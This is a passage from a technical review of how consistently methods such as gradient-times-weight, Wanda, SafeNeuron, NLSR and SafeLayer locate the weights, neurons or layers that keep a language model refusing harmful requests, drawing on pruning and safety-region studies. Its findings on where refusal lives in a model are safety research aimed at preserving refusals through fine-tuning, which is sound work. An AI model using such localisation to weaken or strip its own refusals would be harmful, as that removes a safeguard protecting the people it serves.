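Rank correlation compares whole lists instead of masks. Spearman's version, which *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) applies to the Fisher scores of a model's layers, replaces each score with its position in the list and computes the ordinary correlation between the positions. It runs from −1 for reversed lists to 1 for identical ones. Without ties it equals

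1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) / (N³ − N)

Kendall's tau, in the form that *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) uses, is the probability that two rankings put a given pair of items in the same order. In the previous section, the Fisher score ranked the three weights B, C, A and the signed average ranked them C, B, A. These rankings agree on two of the three pairs, and their Spearman correlation is 0.5.

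Both measures count all positions equally, and 99% of the positions lie outside a 1% mask. If the top 10,000 weights in a list of a million are swapped with the next 10,000, each of these 20,000 weights moves 10,000 places. The Spearman correlation between the two lists is still 0.99999, yet their top 1% masks share no weights. In general, swapping the top share q of a long list with the next q lowers the correlation by only 12q³. The rank correlation of 0.9998 that Eswar and colleagues found between two Wanda rankings could therefore occur even if the top 2.5% had been completely replaced.

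Real scores are unlikely to swap places so neatly. A more realistic example is two lists of bell-curve scores with a correlation of 0.89 (Spearman 0.88). Numerical integration shows that they share about 85% of their top halves but only 52% of their top 1%, an IoU of 0.35. Part of this difference is due to chance, since two random halves share 50% on average. After Kuncheva's correction for chance, the agreement is 0.70 for the top half and 0.52 for the top 1%.

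*Why the tails come apart* (2015) describes the same pattern outside machine learning. The highest earners tend to be very intelligent, but their intelligence is less extreme than their income. A score near the top of one list usually reflects both real importance and some luck, and the luck does not carry over to the other list. In the bell-curve example, a weight at the top 1% cut-off in one list has a 29% chance of making the top 1% of the other, while a weight at the top 0.1% cut-off has an 82% chance.

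Some rank measures emphasise the top of the ranking. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of Kendall's tau in which pairs that include a high-ranked item count for more. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) uses rank-biased overlap, which averages the overlap of the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, counting shorter lists more heavily. These measures suit search engines, where first place matters more than tenth. A mask freezes every weight above the cut-off in the same way, so the order of those weights has no effect. For freezing, the overlap at the actual cut-off is more relevant, ideally reported with the overlap at a few neighbouring cut-offs.

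### Near-ties at the cut-off

With a cut-off, a small difference in score can decide whether a weight is frozen or trainable. How much this matters depends on how many weights have scores close to the cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, almost half of the weights in a 1% mask score no more than 10% above the cut-off. Another group of weights, about 80% as large as the mask, falls short of the cut-off by 10% or less.

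Small errors in the scores can therefore replace much of a mask. As estimated in the previous section, a per-example gradient-times-weight score typically varies by about 7% between samples of 128 examples. If the scores followed a bell curve, this variation alone would replace about a quarter of the weights in a 1% mask and reduce the IoU to about 0.6. Scores with a longer upper tail are more spread out near the cut-off, so fewer weights would cross it.

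In genetics, lists of top-ranked genes can overlap very little. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* drew random groups of patients from a pool of 1,372 and listed the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival in each group. Two lists overlapped by an average of 1.33% when each group had 100 patients, and by only 16.56% when each had 600. Many genes have similar associations with survival, so it takes a lot of data to determine which belong in the top 100.

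IoU counts every replaced weight equally, whether it was the most important weight in the model or one replaced by another of almost equal score, which may do little harm. One way to distinguish these cases is to check how far below the cutoff the lost weights fell. In the bell-curve example with a correlation of 0.89, only 52% of one list's top 1% is in the other's top 1%, but about 70% is in its top 2% and about 90% in its top 5%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about where the boundary lies, and a developer could cover most of it by freezing a somewhat larger mask. A larger mask would help much less if the lost weights were scattered over the whole list. Li and colleagues raise the similar possibility that safety regions are rough areas without a precise boundary.

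### Different sets can do the same job

Even a very low overlap does not show that two masks would protect a behaviour differently. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched the small language model GPT-2 for circuits, which are sets of connections between the model's components that can perform a task when all the other connections are cut. In each test sentence, two people are named, one gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name at the end. By penalising overlap during the search, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. The circuits shared 96 connections, an IoU of 4.1%.

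This overlap is about twice what chance predicts, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. GPT-2 has 32,491 such connections, so random sets of these sizes would share about 46, for an IoU of 1.9%. The circuits are still very different, even though they overlap more than random sets would.

They also ran the search without the penalty from 20 random starting points. The circuits averaged 987 connections and almost always gave the right answer, but only 20 connections were in all of them, so the 20-set IoU was 0.30%. The n-set number again exaggerates the disagreement. Two circuits share at least 120 connections on average, according to the counting argument applied to the reported union of 6,560 connections, while chance would give about 30.

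The small core can matter more than its size suggests. In the runs with the penalty, the 11 connections common to all the circuits were enough on their own to get the right name over 90% of the time, but IoU gives each of them the same weight as a connection that contributes almost nothing. Even so, the core was replaceable. When Chen and colleagues reduced it to three connections, split the task into its two sentence patterns and excluded all three connections, the search still found small circuits that performed each pattern well.

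High overlap doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared two gradient-based ways of finding circuits in GPT-2. One multiplies a gradient by the change caused by cutting a connection, much as gradient-times-weight does for deleting a weight. The other uses integrated gradients, as Eswar and colleagues did for rows. Both found circuits that included most of the components of reference circuits from earlier research, but on many tasks the circuits from integrated gradients reproduced the model's behaviour better. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap cannot replace testing what a circuit does.

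Some stability measures try to allow for features that can substitute for one another. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several that adjust for similarity between the selected features. On all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven features, they gave very different results from the unadjusted measure. Using them on masks would require knowing which weights can substitute for each other, and the pairwise similarities of 7 billion weights would be about as hard to compute as the pairwise curvatures in the previous section.

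A more practical, direct test is to fine-tune the same model on the same data, once with each mask frozen, and compare how many harmful requests the resulting models comply with. Each run needs repeating with several seeds, because harmful compliance varies even between otherwise identical runs.

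## Changing the calibration data: evidence from pruning

Most experiments that swap calibration sets come from pruning research. Some compare the resulting masks, which shows directly whether the ranking changed. Many only test how well the pruned models perform. This is weaker evidence, because models with different masks can perform equally well, and performance can differ even when the mask is the same.

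### How the data enters the score

A Wanda score is the size of a weight multiplied by its input norm, and the calibration text affects only the norm. If two weights in the same row are 0.5 and 0.4, and their input norms on one corpus are 10 and 11, they score 5.0 and 4.4. If the second norm is 13 on another corpus and the first is unchanged, the smaller weight scores 5.2 and ranks above the larger one.

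All the weights in a column receive the same input, so Wanda uses the same input norm to score them. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the calibration text affects almost 17 million scores through only 4,096 numbers. Gradient-times-weight uses a separate gradient for every weight, so the data can change the ranking in many more ways, and evidence that Wanda masks are stable would not show that gradient-times-weight masks are too.

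SparseGPT, the other method that most of these studies use, also scores weights from their inputs. After deleting weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to keep each matrix's outputs on the calibration text close to the originals. Two copies of a model pruned with SparseGPT can therefore behave differently because of differences in their masks or in their remaining weights. Wanda does not change the remaining weights, so any difference in behaviour between two Wanda-pruned copies must come from their masks.

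Little of the evidence concerns gradient-times-weight itself. In *NIRVANA*, Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025) remove whole neurons and attention heads using a version of this score that replaces the loss with the model's output. They write that pruning decisions "depend critically" on the calibration data, and select examples that keep the pruned model's outputs close to the original's.

### Overlap between the masks

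*Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor* (2024) compares masks calibrated for general text, healthcare or law, each of which keeps half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B. In the matrices where two masks agreed least, both kept the same 35% of the matrix's weights. Perfect agreement would give 50%, and chance would give 25%. Each mask therefore shared 70% of its kept weights with the other, which gives an IoU of 0.54 and a Kuncheva index of 0.40. The masks generally agreed less in attention matrices than in feed-forward ones.

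Changing the language of the calibration data affects which weights are pruned much more in some matrices than in others. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*. They used SparseGPT to delete half the weights of Llama-3-8B, calibrating with German, English or Chinese text, and compared which weights were deleted. In the first layer's query, key and value matrices, which prepare the inputs to attention, the IoU was above 0.95. It was lower in the matrices that produce the final output of each attention and feed-forward block, especially in the early layers.

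These comparisons leave out some of the disagreement between masks. Kurz and colleagues drew three samples of text in each language, made a mask from each sample, and compared only the weights that all three masks deleted, which excludes many weights near the cut-off. They did this because samples of the same language also produced different masks, particularly in the attention output matrices after the 20th layer.

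Similar calibration texts tend to produce similar masks. For the language model Gemma, *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning* (2025) reports that masks from two maths datasets were much more alike than masks from maths and translation data. *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a trained predictor that selects 3 billion of a model's 6 billion parameters for each input. The parameters it selected for college computer science questions overlapped most with those it selected for coding instructions. Two collections of harmful prompts are probably more like two maths datasets than like maths and translation, so their masks should agree better than the masks for healthcare and law.

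Most of these masks keep about half the weights, whereas a safety region may contain 1%. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) compares masks that keep only 5%. Six rules for choosing training examples led to masks with an IoU roughly ten times the chance value of 0.026, which means that two masks shared about 40% of their weights. But training on different examples had also changed the weights, so the calibration data was not the only difference. The paper interprets the result as a shared core surrounded by weights that the task does not need, but overlap alone cannot show that the other weights are unnecessary.

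Even the choice of which whole layers to remove can change. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed seven or nine layers from three 8-billion-parameter models. When they chose layers by perplexity on web text, they mostly removed neighbouring layers from the middle and later parts of the model, whereas choosing by performance on commonsense questions gave a more scattered set. The two procedures used different measures of damage as well as different data, so the data may explain only part of the change.

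### Accuracy of the pruned models

Researchers generally assumed that these pruning methods were robust to the choice of calibration text until Williams and Aletras (2023) tested this in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*. They drew ten sets of 128 passages from C4, a collection of web text, and used each set to prune LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT, deleting two of every four weights. Accuracy ranged from 52.7% to 61.7% on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and from 66.4% to 73.0% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. RTE has far fewer questions than the other tests, as Williams and Aletras point out, so the BoolQ range is better evidence.

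The average score over all the tests varied little across the ten C4 sets, with a mean of 53.9% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Changing the source of the text had a somewhat larger effect, with averages ranging from 52.0% for Wikipedia to 54.0% for another web collection. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) later found that C4 gives consistently good results but not the best, and that calibrating on arithmetic problems often works as well or better.

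In a more recent experiment, even the scores on individual tests were steady. *OPTIMA* (2025) reports results for Llama-3.2-1B after Wanda removed half its weights, using five draws of 128 calibration samples from C4. The standard deviation was 0.05 points for average accuracy and at most 0.23 for any single test. But several scores were close to guessing, including 26.4% on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, so a different mask could hardly have lowered them.

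Three other studies compare more varied sources of calibration data. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing et al., 2026) tested 15 datasets and several mixtures. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (Ding, Sun et al., 2025) used nine datasets for calibration and 24 for testing. *GRASPrune* (Wang, Xiao et al., 2026) tried three corpora with a method that learns which feed-forward neurons and groups of attention heads to keep.

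| Study | Model and method | Weights removed | Range of an average | Range on one test or ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 60% | 66.0 to 68.8 (two commonsense tests) | Maths: 14.5 to 52.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 60% | 34.0 to 34.9 (four abilities) | Code: 1.3 to 8.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, GRASPrune | 20% | 59.4 to 62.1 (five tests) | Harder science questions: 35.2 to 39.5 |
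| Ding and colleagues | OPT-6.7B, three methods for the average, Wanda for the single test | 50% for the average | 52.1 to 54.1 (24 tests) | Yelp reviews: 52.5 to 74.2 |

The figures for maths, code and the average of four abilities are percentages of the original model's score that remained after pruning. The other figures are accuracies.

The first two rows show different ways an average can hide a loss. In the SparseGPT experiment, the model kept 14.5% of its maths score when calibrated on C4 and 52.2% when calibrated on MetaMath, a maths dataset. The two commonsense tests could not detect this difference because they contain no maths problems. For general language and knowledge, the order was reversed, with 60.7% for C4 and 46.2% for MetaMath. The Wanda average included all four abilities, but it stayed within 0.9 points across four sources because gains in some abilities cancelled losses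 in others.

The choice of corpus made much less difference with Wanda than with SparseGPT. Across a wider range of calibration sets, including mixtures, the four-ability average varied by 4.4 points with Wanda and 18.8 with SparseGPT. Xu and colleagues suggest that SparseGPT's adjustment of the surviving weights contributes to its larger variation. Deleting the smallest weights without using calibration text gave an average of 9.5%, while every Wanda mask gave at least 34%. Very different kinds of calibration text therefore seem to give Wanda much of the same benefit.

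### Which abilities are sensitive

Ding and colleagues found that sentiment classification was among the tasks most sensitive to the choice of calibration data. They averaged results over three pruning methods, each removing 25% or 50% of the weights. Across the nine calibration sets, accuracy ranged from 60.7% to 68.6% on IMDB film reviews, but only from 89.8% to 91.3% on SciQ science questions.

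Individual models varied far more. Wanda-pruned LLaMA-3-8B correctly classified 96.9% of Yelp reviews as positive or negative after calibration on the newspaper text in PTB, but only 50.0%, no better than guessing, after calibration on SST2. Wanda doesn't change the weights it keeps, so the two masks must have differed in weights that mattered for the task.

SST2 is itself a sentiment dataset, made of sentences from film reviews, so calibrating on examples of an ability can fail to preserve it. Repetition in the calibration text may be one reason. Across 15 sources of calibration text, Xu and colleagues found that Wanda tended to preserve less general ability when the text had more repeated phrases (rank correlation −0.79). Recorded refusals often begin with the same apology, so a calibration set made only of refusals might have a similar weakness.

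Matching the calibration data to the task often helps, though. Kurz and colleagues compared seven calibration languages for Wanda and SparseGPT. Calibrating in the test language gave the best accuracy in 8 of 25 comparisons with Wanda and 18 of 25 with SparseGPT, against about 4 expected by chance for each method.

Some large swings may come from a bias towards one answer. RTE, BoolQ and Yelp each offer two answers, and a model that calls every review positive scores about 50% on Yelp. Using another pruning method, Ding and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B scored 50.0% on Yelp with 10% of its weights removed and 54.2% with 60% removed. Removing more weights is unlikely to have made the model better at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Refusing or complying is also roughly a two-way choice, and small changes might shift it just as easily. A bias between two answers cannot explain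 every swing, however, because a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters ranged from 35.7% to 66.6% under Wanda on a science test that usually offers four options.

Other abilities look stable across calibration sets because every mask damages them. Kurz and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on English questions that it had to answer from memory. It scored 38.3 before pruning and between 18.1 and 20.3 after SparseGPT removed half its weights, whichever of six languages they used for calibration. Wang and colleagues found that removing 20% of LLaMA-2-7B's parameters reduced its accuracy on maths word problems from 14.6% to zero, but its accuracy on BoolQ only from 77.9% to 66.1%. They did not vary the calibration corpus in that experiment, so it shows which abilities are sensitive to pruning, but not which are sensitive to calibration data.

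### Stable accuracy does not prove a stable ranking

The range of average accuracy in the table is a poor measure of how much the mask changed between corpora, although Wang and colleagues conclude from its narrowness that their ranking is "reasonably stable". After choosing a mask, their method uses calibration text again to rescale the neurons and heads it keeps. When they held the mask fixed and changed only the text for rescaling, average accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 61.4%, about as much as when they learned a new mask.

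The average also hid a large difference in how well the model predicted particular text. Its perplexity on PTB was 64 with a mask learned on Wikipedia articles and 12 with a mask learned on PTB.

A mask can also change without much effect on performance. Wang and colleagues learned a mask that kept half the parameters of the prunable neurons and heads, and compared successive versions 200 steps apart. The corpus stayed the same, but about 10% to 20% of the selected neurons and heads still changed between versions after the mask had largely settled. Longer training barely improved perplexity. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining changes to neurons and heads near the cut-off.

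Performance after light pruning is an especially poor measure of how much the pruning masks differ, because the model can function without many of the deleted weights. With SparseGPT removing 30% of the weights, the best calibration mixture in the study by Xu and colleagues beat C4 by 4.6 points. The gap grew to 18.8 points at 60%. The two masks at 30% could have differed considerably without causing much damage. Retraining after pruning can also hide such differences, because the remaining weights can partly compensate for the deleted ones.

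For freezing, the position of the cut-off adds to the uncertainty. The least similar masks for general text and healthcare shared 70% of the top half. If the underlying scores followed bell curves, that overlap would imply a correlation of about 0.59, and the two sets of scores would share only about 18% of their top 1% (an IoU of 0.10). Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the true overlap at the top could be quite different.

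Wherever the cut-off lies, an average over ordinary tests could hide a loss of refusals, just as the commonsense average hid the loss of maths. A single attack success rate can also hide losses. Suppose a test contains ten equally large categories of harmful request, and a mask preserves refusals in nine, but compliance in the tenth rises from zero to 50%. The overall rate rises by only 5 points, which is the median difference Cao and colleagues found between fine-tuning runs that differed only in random seed. A developer would need the rate for each category, over several seeds, to notice that the mask had failed for one kind of request.

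## Changing the harmful prompts: evidence from safety regions

The pruning studies mostly compare large masks made from ordinary text. Li and colleagues tested small masks made for refusal, some containing only the top 1% of weights. They computed safety regions from ten sets of harmful prompts and measured how much all ten regions had in common. They released the paper in February 2026 and presented it in July at ACL, a major conference on language processing.

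Li and colleagues test convergent identifiability, the requirement that different safety datasets lead to the same region. Some earlier studies had used a single set of prompts, and Wei and colleagues drew several samples but did not check whether they led to the same weights. Li and colleagues argue that a safety region should be a property of the model, so even prompts about drugs and prompts about cybercrime should lead to the same region. If a method met this requirement perfectly, the regions it found from different datasets would have an intersection over union (IoU) of 1.

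### Four methods and ten sets of prompts

The four methods select parts of very different sizes. Wei and colleagues' procedure ranks individual weights, and Li and colleagues ran it with both gradient-times-weight and Wanda scores. SafeNeuron ranks neurons (whole rows or columns) by how much the model's internal state changes without them. It keeps those that consistently rank in the top 1,000 or 2,000 of their matrix across a set of harmful prompts. NLSR trains LoRA matrices that make the model safer and selects the largest 20% of their entries. SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers.

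For each of the first three methods, one prompt set came from the source the method's inventors had used, and the other nine came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a family of public datasets that label questions and answers by type and severity of harm. Each set covered many kinds of harm. NLSR's original prompts also came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so all ten of its sets share a source.

For the two weight-level scores, each set paired 128 harmful prompts with short refusals. Such refusals are nearly the same whatever the request, so the experiment varied the prompts much more than the answers. Some of the overlap could therefore come from weights that affect how the model words an apology.

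| Method | Examples per set | Models | Ten-set IoU | Ten-set IoU after subtracting utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-weight | 128 | 4 | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda | 128 | 4 | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 200 | 4 | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR | 2,000 | 3 | 0.01 to 0.45 | 0.001 to 0.09 |

The models were from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 to 13 billion parameters. The ranges for the weight-level scores also cover different cut-offs, and larger masks overlapped more. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the gradient-times-weight IoU rose from 0.29 for the top 1% of weights to 0.42 for the top 9%.

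Wanda's higher overlap is what one would expect, since the prompts affect its scores only through the input norms.

Li and colleagues drew the original AdvBench set five times with different seeds, and the IoU for the weight-level scores hardly changed (the standard deviation was at most 0.007 before subtraction). But the other nine sets stayed the same each time, so this spread does not measure how much the result would change with ten new sets.

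The IoU of 0.01 for NLSR on Mistral is hard to interpret because NLSR trains new matrices for each prompt set, while the other methods score the weights of one fixed model. LoRA changes the model by adding the product of two small matrices, and many different pairs have the same product. For example, swapping two columns of the first matrix and the matching two rows of the second moves the large entries to new positions but leaves the product unchanged. Two training runs could therefore change the model in the same way and still have a low IoU.

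### Why subtracting utility weights lowers the overlap

Li and colleagues next computed a utility region from harmless instructions and removed it from all ten safety regions, which reduced the overlap among the safety regions for every method. For gradient-times-weight on Llama-2-7B-chat, removing the top 2% of utility weights from the top 1% of safety weights cut the IoU from 0.29 to 0.18.

Subtraction removes weights from both the intersection and the union of the ten regions, so it lowers the IoU only if it removes a larger share of the intersection than of the union. Suppose the union has 10,000 weights and 2,900 of them are in all ten regions, for an IoU of 0.29. If subtraction removed 3,000 weights from the union at random, about 870 would come from the 2,900 common weights, and the IoU would stay at 0.29. For the IoU to fall to 0.18, about 1,640 of the 3,000 must come from the common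 weights.

The weights shared by every safety region were therefore especially likely to rank high on harmless instructions too. Some may score highly on almost any text because they are large or receive strong inputs. Li and colleagues see the drop as a sign that safety and ordinary ability depend on the same weights. They also describe a related study, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), which found that the directions safety training had created in the space of weights strengthened safe and useful behaviour equally.

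The drop also has a statistical cause. Subtraction keeps the weights that score above the cut-off for refusals but below the one for harmless instructions. Many of these weights probably lie close to one of the cut-offs, so changing a few prompts could change which weights are kept. Overlap could therefore fall even if the model did have a set of weights that served only refusal.

Most of the fall came from subtracting the very highest-ranked utility weights.

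| Utility weights subtracted from the top 1% safety region, Llama-2-7B-chat | Gradient-times-weight IoU | Wanda IoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Top 1% | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Top 2% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Top 9% | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Subtracting the top 1% reduced Wanda's overlap by almost half and that of gradient-times-weight by about a third. Much of Wanda's apparent stability therefore came from weights that matter for text in general. SafeNeuron's overlap fell even more, by about 70%, from well above that of gradient-times-weight to slightly below it.

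This is a problem for developers who use subtraction, because the weights they freeze are the ones that depend most on their choice of prompts.

### How much the ten regions have in common

Li and colleagues describe the regions as "highly fragmented". For each result, the counting limits derived earlier give the smallest and largest possible size of the common core, as a share of the average region.

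| Ten-set IoU | Where it occurred | Smallest possible core | Largest possible core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | Lowest for gradient-times-weight | 30% | 80% |
| 0.46 | Highest for gradient-times-weight | 49% | 89% |
| 0.55 | Lowest for Wanda | 58% | 92% |
| 0.15 | Lowest for gradient-times-weight after subtraction | 16% | 64% |
| 0.25 | Lowest for Wanda after subtraction | 27% | 77% |
| 0.01 | NLSR on Mistral | 1% | 9% |

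Before subtraction, two regions share at least 66% of their weights on average, even in the worst gradient-times-weight result. After subtraction, the lowest IoU is 0.15, at which two regions share at least about half of their weights, far more than expected by chance.

Li and colleagues also added the sets one at a time, using SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after subtraction. When they started with the original set and then added the nine PKU-SafeRLHF sets, the overlap seemed to settle, and the last set lowered it by only 3.3%. When they added the original set last, it lowered the overlap by 23.7%. The nine PKU-SafeRLHF sets were almost identical in meaning, as measured by a language model's embeddings, and the original set was slightly different. They conclude that the overlap does not converge, and that regions overlap less as the prompts become less similar.

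Testing stability with prompts from only one source can therefore be misleading. With just the nine similar sets, the region could have seemed stable.

However, the test also gives some evidence of a stable core. Even if the 23.7% drop came entirely from a smaller intersection rather than a larger union, the region from the original set would still contain 76% of the neurons common to the other nine. This assumes the drop is a relative change, which is how Li and colleagues report the fall from 0.29 to 0.18. So most of the neurons common to the nine sets were also found using prompts from a different source, even after subtraction.

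The IoU of all ten regions was 0.19, so it must have been about 0.25 for the regions from the nine PKU-SafeRLHF sets alone. The change of source therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement. Most of it was among sets with the same source and nearly the same average meaning. This probably reflects which 200 prompts each set happened to contain.

### Sets about a single kind of harm

Refusals of different kinds of request might still depend on partly different weights. To test this, Li and colleagues built prompt sets that each covered one kind of harm. They made five for the weight-level scores (cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence) and twelve for SafeNeuron. They then checked whether more similar sets produced regions that overlapped more.

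| Score | Model | Pairs of sets | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-weight | Llama-2-7B-chat | 10 | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Gradient-times-weight | Llama-2-13B-chat | 10 | 0.67 to 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Wanda | Both | 10 | 0.74 to 0.77 | 0.01 |
| SafeNeuron | Several | 66 | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.02 for the 0.28 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if prompt similarity made no difference. For gradient-times-weight on the smaller model, it is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

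Even the lower p-values are weaker evidence than they seem, because the ten pairs come from only five sets. If the drugs set were unusual for some unrelated reason, it would affect four of the ten pairs, but the p-values appear to treat every pair as a separate observation. Shuffling the category labels and counting how often a random order fits at least as well would avoid this problem, but five categories have only 120 possible orders, so even a perfect match could not give a p-value below about 0.008.

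Li and colleagues suggest that the weight-level scores are more sensitive to the meaning of the prompts than SafeNeuron is, but there is too little data to settle this. A correlation of 0.53 from ten independent pairs would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.87, which includes every SafeNeuron result.

The kind of harm in the prompts could plausibly affect which safety regions are found. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) studied models' internal activity rather than their weights. It took the signal for each category of harm and removed the part shared with harm in general. The remainder could still make a model refuse, although the strength of the effect differed among the three models tested. If refusal has both a shared part and a part specific to each category, then prompts about drugs and prompts about cybercrime should lead to somewhat different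 regions, and a method that found identical ones would be missing the category-specific part.

For that reason, convergent identifiability may be too strict a requirement when each set covers only one kind of harm. It makes more sense for sets that mix many kinds, like the ten in the main experiment. A developer who wants to protect refusals in general would need a mixed set.

### Layers are easier to find than their boundaries

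Li and colleagues got a mixed result with SafeLayer, which works on a much coarser scale. Its first stage compares how a model represents pairs of harmless prompts with how it represents pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt. The two kinds of pair look alike in the early layers, then a gap opens in the middle layers and later levels off. Li and colleagues saw this pattern in all four models they tried, at about the same layers for all ten sets of harmful prompts.

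The second stage is meant to find exactly where the safety layers end. It multiplies the weights in a run of layers by a constant, extends the run one layer at a time, and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. If the constant is above 1, the count should peak when the run reaches the last safety layer.

Li and colleagues could not reproduce this stage. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so they tried keyword matching and GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed closely with a human rater, but neither method gave the published number of refusals for Llama 2, even with no layers scaled. Across three sets of questions, the peaks fell at different layers: 16, 20, 24 and 29 for Llama 2, and 13, 16 and 28 for Llama 3. For Gemma, the curve on the original questions was too smooth to show a boundary.

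Part of this is a failure to reproduce a measurement, which doesn't show that the layers themselves vary. The differing peaks are better evidence that they do, because Li and colleagues counted refusals the same way for all three sets.

The middle of the network also seems to matter for refusal when studied by other methods. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted blocks of layers between safety-trained models and their base versions, and the same region, around layers 8 to 11, stood out in both pairs of models. This is suggestive at most, because there were only two pairs and the test prompts were heavily filtered. Still, it fits the result from SafeLayer's first stage that the rough location is reproducible but the exact boundary isn't.

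### Is there a stable safety region?

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable region that is independent of the dataset. This is clearly right by their standard, which requires the regions to be identical. They also make the stronger claim that the methods seem to find "dataset-specific patterns rather than universal safety mechanisms". The numbers don't support this for the weight-level scores or SafeNeuron, where the regions share a substantial core. Whether that core is specific to refusal is less certain, because removing the utility weights also removed much of it.

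Near-ties at the cut-off also make an IoU of 1 almost unattainable. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), which tests claims that particular neurons cause a model to make things up, uses lower thresholds. It treats an average pairwise IoU below 0.7 as a warning sign when the data are resamples of one dataset. Across different datasets, it raises a concern only if the overlap is near zero. Of the results before subtraction, only NLSR on Mistral would be likely to fail the threshold for different datasets.

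The study's main gap is that it does not measure how much masks must overlap to protect refusals equally well. Li and colleagues did not compare how often the models refused after fine-tuning with each of the ten regions frozen. They present their results as a diagnosis of consistency that does not overturn the successes earlier studies reported for some of these methods, and they leave the link between overlap and safety to future work. They also note that they used mostly English data, a few models of moderate size and one kind of overlap measure.

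They offer three possible explanations for the low overlap. Refusal may depend on parts spread widely through the network, with different prompts activating different parts. The safety region may be approximate, with no clear boundary. Or other neurons may take over a region's function when it is frozen.

The rough-edge explanation fits the higher overlap of larger masks and the substantial core. Spread-out, input-dependent mechanisms would fit the single-category results, if those hold up with more categories. Compensation could explain why freezing a correctly identified region fails, but it explains unstable rankings only indirectly, because Li and colleagues scored a fully intact model each time and there was nothing to compensate for. If several neurons can do the same job, their scores may be close, and small changes in the prompts could then determine which of them are selected.

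There is some evidence for such backups. A separate team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), searched ten models that take both text and images for neurons that cause refusals of harmful text, in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They fixed each confirmed neuron at its average activity on safe prompts, then searched again for others, for a total of three rounds. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the eventual total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, the rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Some of the neurons found later may have been detectable from the start but missed, because each round could test only a limited number of candidates. Repeating the search without fixing any neurons would show how many.

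The same study tested how the neurons affect behaviour, which Li and colleagues' overlap figures do not show. Li, Zhang and colleagues found the neurons using prompts from three public collections and then silenced them all. The refusal rate fell by an average of 19 percentage points on unseen prompts from those collections and by 10 points on prompts from a fourth. The effect carried over to the fourth collection in all ten models, but in Gemma-4-31B it shrank from 17.5 points to 2. Neurons chosen with one group of prompts can therefore affect refusals on others, though the size of the effect may depend heavily on the model.

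### A method with much higher overlap

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the ten-set comparison. The most striking contrary result comes from Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose method, *NeST*, strengthens refusals by training only selected neurons. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the neurons' activity, and selected the neurons it relied on most to recognise harm. When they repeated this with a second collection of harmful prompts, the two selections had an average IoU of 0.90 across ten models, and at least 0.84 in each model.

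This figure is not directly comparable with SafeNeuron's much lower 0.48 to 0.62, because it measures the overlap between two sets and SafeNeuron's measure the overlap among ten. By the counting argument, SafeNeuron's figures correspond to average pairwise IoUs of at least about 0.67 to 0.77, and they could be as high as 0.9. Behrouzi and colleagues also used the same harmless prompts both times, so half of the classifier's training data did not change. Changing only the classifier's random seed reduced the overlap more than changing the harmful prompts did, to an average of 0.77.

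Their neurons also help a classifier recognise harmful prompts, but may not help the model refuse them. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even though they complied with many more of the harmful ones. The neurons that are easiest to find again may therefore belong to the part of the process that fine-tuning leaves intact, so freezing them might do little to preserve refusals.

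## Changing the random seed or the number of examples

Much of the disagreement among Li and colleagues' safety regions arose between sets of prompts with the same source and nearly the same meaning, so chance probably plays a large part. Two random seeds can contribute. The calibration seed determines which examples are used to score a fixed model. The training seed controls random choices during training, such as the order of the data, so changing it produces a different model. Scoring more examples reduces the effect of the calibration seed but not that of the training seed.

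### How many examples a stable ranking needs

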